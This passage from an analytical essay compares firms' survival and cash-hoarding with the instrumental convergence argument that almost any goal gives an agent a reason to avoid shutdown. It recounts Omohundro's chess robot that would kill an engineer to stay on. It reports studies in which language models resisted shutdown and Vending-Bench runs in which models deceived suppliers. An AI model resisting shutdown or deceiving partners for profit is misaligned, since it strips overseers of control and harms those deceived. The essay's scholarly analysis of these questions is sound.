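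Selection cannot explain the hoarding in Oprea's experiment. Everyone started each period with a new account, regardless of how the previous period had ended, so the people who set high barriers were not just those left after the others had failed.

The two explanations predict different patterns of cash holdings among real firms. If selection is the cause, young firms should vary widely in how much cash they hold, and the average should rise with age mainly because firms with little cash disappear. If choice is the cause, many firms should hold large reserves from the start or build them up after nearly failing.

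Strong selection for caution should also make old firms safer than young ones, because the reckless firms would fail first. Daepp and colleagues found little sign of this among listed North American companies, whose hazard rate hardly changed with age. However, the most common ending they recorded was a merger, which a large reserve does not prevent.

Asking managers about their motives would not settle the matter. Alchian imagined an economist asking businessmen whether they employ fewer people when wages rise, and all of them saying no. Even if they are telling the truth, the average firm could come to use less labour, because the firms that depend on it most are more likely to fail. Similarly, managers might truthfully say that they never think about survival, even if the firms that last are the ones with the most cash.

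## The general argument that almost any goal gives a reason to stay in existence

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in existence, whether or not it values its own existence. They were writing about artificial agents, but the argument should apply equally to a firm that aims only to make money. Its managers may therefore have a reason to protect it even if they never think about survival. If the argument is sound, the weak claim is one instance of its conclusion.

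### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he starts from an agent that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A robot that is off wins no games, so being turned off is a very bad outcome by its own standard, and it will act to prevent that even if nobody programmed it to fear death. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with this logic, although some very smart people still reject it.

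The argument gives the robot a reason to protect itself only if doing so increases the number of games it can expect to win. Suppose it wins 1,000 games a year and faces a 10% yearly chance that someone will permanently unplug it. It can expect about 10,000 more wins. If it could halve the danger by spending a tenth of its time on guard, it would expect 18,000 wins and should do so. If halving the danger took three-fifths of its time, it would expect only 8,000, so it should accept the risk and keep playing chess.

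Omohundro (2013) goes much further in *Rational agents have universal drives*. The chess robot there strengthens its body, stores its data in several places, and would kill an engineer who kept trying to unplug it, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. The conclusion about killing also requires that the robot care about nothing but chess and that killing the engineer would not deprive it of more games than it saved.

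Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the argument more cautiously. If an agent has a final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, and that goal concerns the future, then in many situations the agent could make the goal more likely to be achieved by acting later. It can only do so if it still exists, so it has an instrumental reason to try to stay in existence. Bostrom calls the wider idea the instrumental convergence thesis: a few means, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

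Bostrom concludes only that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents would care about their survival "to some degree". He also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, for example, even though most have good reason to file them.

The argument also applies to a firm, except that a firm can have a liquidation value, whereas the chess robot gains nothing from being switched off. If a firm's owners would get more from closing it than they could expect from carrying on, Bostrom's argument gives them no reason to preserve it. Otherwise, his conclusion is the weak claim.

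Bostrom's argument applies to agents whose goals extend into the future, and he points out in a footnote that this may include an agent that has finished its work. An agent built to make 32 paperclips could make them and then go on checking for ever that it had made exactly 32, as long as checking had no downside and it had no better way to use its time. A firm, however, has to pay for its checks. A company that exists to build one bridge will stop inspecting it when the next inspection would cost more than it could save, and the owners can then wind the company up.

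### A mathematical version

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to prove a version of Omohundro's thesis. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent takes an action in every region, and its resources determine which actions it can take. The agent's score is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region.

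The main theorem concerns a region that the agent does not care about. Suppose the region offers a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that gives back all the resources it uses and produces new ones. If those new resources would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without using anything from the region, every best plan includes taking them.

Another theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Suppose a company can score 100 without the timber from a certain forest and 120 with it. The company will take the timber if the most it could lose by changing the forest is less than 20.

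These theorems are about acquiring resources, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their framework can represent self-preservation "only crudely". They suggest representing the agent's death with a rule that removes all its useful actions once certain regions enter a certain state. Staying alive would then keep actions available, much as resources do.

With that rule added, the model would support the weak claim but not the strong one. The café's sea wall costs more than it brings in, so it is not a cheap lunch, and the theorems do not imply that the owner should build it. Existence also has no value of its own in the model, because every plan ends with the agent halting and only the state of the universe at that point counts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are useful here mainly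 because they show how much the argument depends on the cost of the means.

### Whether most goals favour survival

The claim that survival serves "almost any" goal requires some way of counting goals. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an early draft of *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. Gallow gives each possible outcome a random value to the agent. Every outcome has the same expected value, values above and below that average are equally likely, and each outcome's value is independent of the others.

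Gallow proves that such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two plans. Given a single choice between staying on and switching off, it is therefore no more likely to stay on than to switch off. It might value a world in which it has switched itself off, and the assumptions don't make this less likely than valuing one in which it stays on.

Gallow finds that the agent will tend to keep its present desires, to leave less to chance, and to prefer acts that lead to more choices later. The preference for more choices can lead the agent to risk its own survival. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds, there are eleven possible plans, and only one avoids the gun. According to Gallow, an agent with random desires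 will probably start by pulling the trigger.

One reader of the draft objected that comparing plans in pairs misses the point. Suppose an agent wants to push a weight as far as possible either left or right, but we do not know which. It has ten turns. It can move the weight one metre a turn by hand, or spend the first turn making a lever and move it ten metres in each of the other nine. "Make a lever, then push left" beats "push right by hand" only if the agent wants the weight to go left, so each plan is equally likely to be the better one. But the agent's best plan starts with making the lever whichever direction it prefers.

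Survival could be like the lever. But the example works because the agent's goal has a pattern, in which ninety metres is better than ten. The random desires Gallow considers need not have a pattern, so an agent with such desires might prefer seven metres to both. When the reader proposed a more complicated world with technology and resources, Gallow replied that it would create two opposing biases. More plans would begin with gaining power, but those plans would also leave more to chance. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger.

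The reader seems right about goals that people would recognise as goals, since most such goals treat similar outcomes similarly. Profit is an extreme case, because two futures are equally good if they pay the owners the same amount at the same times. Once we know that an agent wants money, we can work out whether survival helps it, so the odds for an agent with random desires no longer matter. Gallow's result therefore counts against the words "almost any goal", but not against the weak claim.

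A second counting argument, a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, reaches the opposite conclusion from Gallow's. Thorstad (2026) examines it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In the theorem's model, shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, while staying on leads to several others. As a simplified case, suppose an agent can reach four outcomes by staying on and one by shutting down. If we shuffle the values of all five at random, shutdown is best only one time in five.

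Thorstad objects that the result depends on how we model the agent's possible states. Suppose we replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. One could sensibly reply that counting sheep in a thousand different ways is hardly better than being off, but that reply relies on what the agent values rather than on the number of states.

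Counting the options each choice leaves open might even favour closing a firm. A shop in premises worth £1 million can keep trading, but if its owners closed it and sold the premises, they could use the money for almost anything. They would still need to know which choice is more profitable.

### How strong the reason is

Something can help an agent reach its goals without the agent pursuing it. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but is very unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad would also find money useful, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He adds that people who do pursue money or power differ enormously in how far they will go. Even if an agent values keeping its options open, we can't conclude from that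 how much it would sacrifice to keep them.

A profit-maximiser will spend no more on survival than the expected loss it avoids by doing so, which we can calculate. Thorstad's objection therefore defeats the strong claim but not the weak one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes the related point that survival may help with one of an agent's goals but hinder others, so we cannot tell what the agent will do without knowing all its goals and how it weighs them. This objection does not apply to a pure profit-maximiser, which has only one goal, but it does apply to real owners. The café's owner, for example, may want to make £20,000 a year and to retire to Spain, and the argument from profit covers only the first goal.

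Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The lack of one is a problem for vague goals. For profit, the definition supplies the account, because an action promotes profit if it raises the expected present value of the payouts.

Defenders can reply that they claimed only a default. Omohundro's drives operate unless something counteracts them, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem for an agent that cares a little about a region shows that a competing goal must be strong enough to counteract them. For example, a company that would gain 20 units of value from felling a forest will fell it if it values sparing the forest at only 5.

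Some defenders also told Gallow that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources and technology with few drawbacks, so it would pursue means that people do not bother with. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about its desires. This answer has less force for a firm, because the drawbacks it weighs are costs in money. Survival is sometimes very cheap for a firm. A solvent company that faces strike-off over missing accounts can survive by paying an accountant to prepare them, and a profit-maximiser with a business worth keeping will do so.

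The argument is strongest when protection is free. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its off button. The agent's preferences meet several consistency conditions, and it cares only about what happens afterwards, not about how it treats the button. If it prefers what would follow from staying on, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. If it prefers what would follow from being off, it will itself try to press the button. This matches the exit rule for firms. But the theorem ignores the cost of guarding the button, and the strong claim usually fails because of that cost.

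Tests on language models give some support to the idea that agents try to stay in existence by default. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models.

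Thorstad thinks we can learn little about disasters from these results, since nothing serious was at stake and most of the models did not behave this way. The results are more useful for the argument about goals. The models that did behave this way stayed on to finish a task, and mostly stopped doing so once the instructions ranked shutdown above it. This is roughly what Omohundro's definition of a drive predicts, although some of the models may simply have misunderstood what the researchers wanted.

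### When a successor would do as well

All these versions of the argument assume that the goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent disappears, which is false if something else will carry on the work equally well. Bostrom comes close to saying this about software. A program that can move between machines or make exact copies of itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, and he suggests that the continuity of its goals might then be a key part of what survival means.

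The same reasoning applies to companies. The company in the earlier worked example earned 10 a year, and patient owners with nothing to sell would pay up to 1 a year to lower its hazard rate by one percentage point. Suppose that whenever the company fails, a new one with the same owners can take over its customers at once and earn the same amount. The owners would then receive 10 a year for ever, worth 200 at a discount rate of 5%, however often the companies failed, so they would have no reason to pay to make any one company last longer.

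If each replacement cost 20 to set up, the owners would lose 20 per failure and would pay up to 0.2 a year for the same reduction in the hazard rate. There is reason to preserve the original only to the extent that replacing it is expensive or difficult.

A subsidiary that takes over its parent's business can keep earning for the same shareholders, but a buyer earns for itself, so the old owners lose out unless the price is at least what the firm was worth to them. If they get that price, they no longer benefit from the firm's separate existence, and it makes no difference to them if the buyer closes it the next day.

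Omohundro thinks that an agent with copies will usually still protect itself. Losing one copy matters less when there are many, but each copy is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Owners have a similar worry when they hand a business to new managers, who may spend money on large offices instead of paying it out as dividends. This doubt restores part of the reason to preserve the original agent, but would restore all of it only if the owners expected the successor to earn them nothing.

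A copy may also add to the original's work instead of replacing it. Two chess robots can win twice as many games as one, so each still has a reason to keep playing. But if a sea front has only enough customers for one café, two cannot earn twice as much, and an owner of both should probably close the worse one. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goals might serve those goals by destroying itself and letting the stronger one take control.

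Bostrom considers preserving goals more fundamental than surviving, since an agent whose goals change may stop working towards the old ones. Southan, Ward and Semler disagree, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The dispute matters less for a company, because its shareholders are separate people who can still want money after the managers lose interest in it, and they can appoint new managers.

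### Corporations as artificial maximisers

People have often compared corporations with the single-minded machines in these arguments. In 2017 the novelist Charles Stross called corporations a slow form of artificial intelligence, and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang likened technology companies to the AI systems their founders feared. A company can have one overriding aim, command far more resources than any individual, and outlive its founders. If a chess robot would resist being switched off, a profit-maximising company might be expected to resist closure.

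The comparison fails because a company's money goes to people who still exist after it has dissolved, whereas the chess robot can win no more games once it is switched off. Altaba's shareholders voted to end the company and collected billions of dollars. A robot that aimed to put as much money as possible in its owners' hands would likewise let them switch it off if they gained by it. Omohundro's robot is closer to a company that keeps all its earnings and never has to pay them out.

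A company may also not be a single agent with one consistent set of preferences. Omohundro argues that capable agents will become consistent because inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better.

A board of perfectly sensible directors can end up in the same position. Suppose that three directors must decide whether to close a company, sell it or carry on, and rank the options like this:

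| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Close | Sell | Carry on |
| Director B | Sell | Carry on | Close |
| Director C | Carry on | Close | Sell |

Two of the three board members prefer closing to selling, two prefer selling to carrying on, and two prefer carrying on to closing. The board as a whole therefore has no best option, and whether the company survives may depend on the order of the votes. Omohundro recognised this problem in his talk, saying that irrationality in a collective agent often comes from conflict between individually rational parts.

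Jensen and Meckling, who regard the firm as a legal fiction, would go further and deny that it has any preferences, consistent or inconsistent. When a company appears to be trying to survive, its managers may just be trying to keep their jobs.

Defenders of the comparison can answer that inconsistent companies lose out to rivals, so companies that last should behave more and more like single agents. Omohundro makes this argument about economic competition, but adds that competition only creates pressure to fix weaknesses that others are currently exploiting. He expects a machine that can examine and rewrite itself to remove the rest, but a company cannot rewrite how its directors think.

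How much the objection matters depends on the company. A café run by a sole owner with no debts is close to being a single agent, so Bostrom's argument applies to it fairly directly. For a large listed company, it is safer to ask who would gain from its survival and whether they control the decision.

### Language models in charge of a business

Vending-Bench offers a direct, though limited, test of an AI agent told to make money. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. The business fails if it cannot pay its daily fees. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model started with $500 and played six times. GPT-6 Sol finished with $14,428 on average, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235, while GPT-6 Astra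 held the record at $15,515. The models kept their businesses going, but this does not show that they cared about survival, because a business that failed early would also have scored badly. All three new models deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, so some were willing to act dishonestly for money. Separating the survival motive from the profit motive would take a version in which closing early sometimes made more money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer test with real businesses, came closer to this by accident. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, all fifteen businesses lost money, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89, which it would have avoided by never opening.
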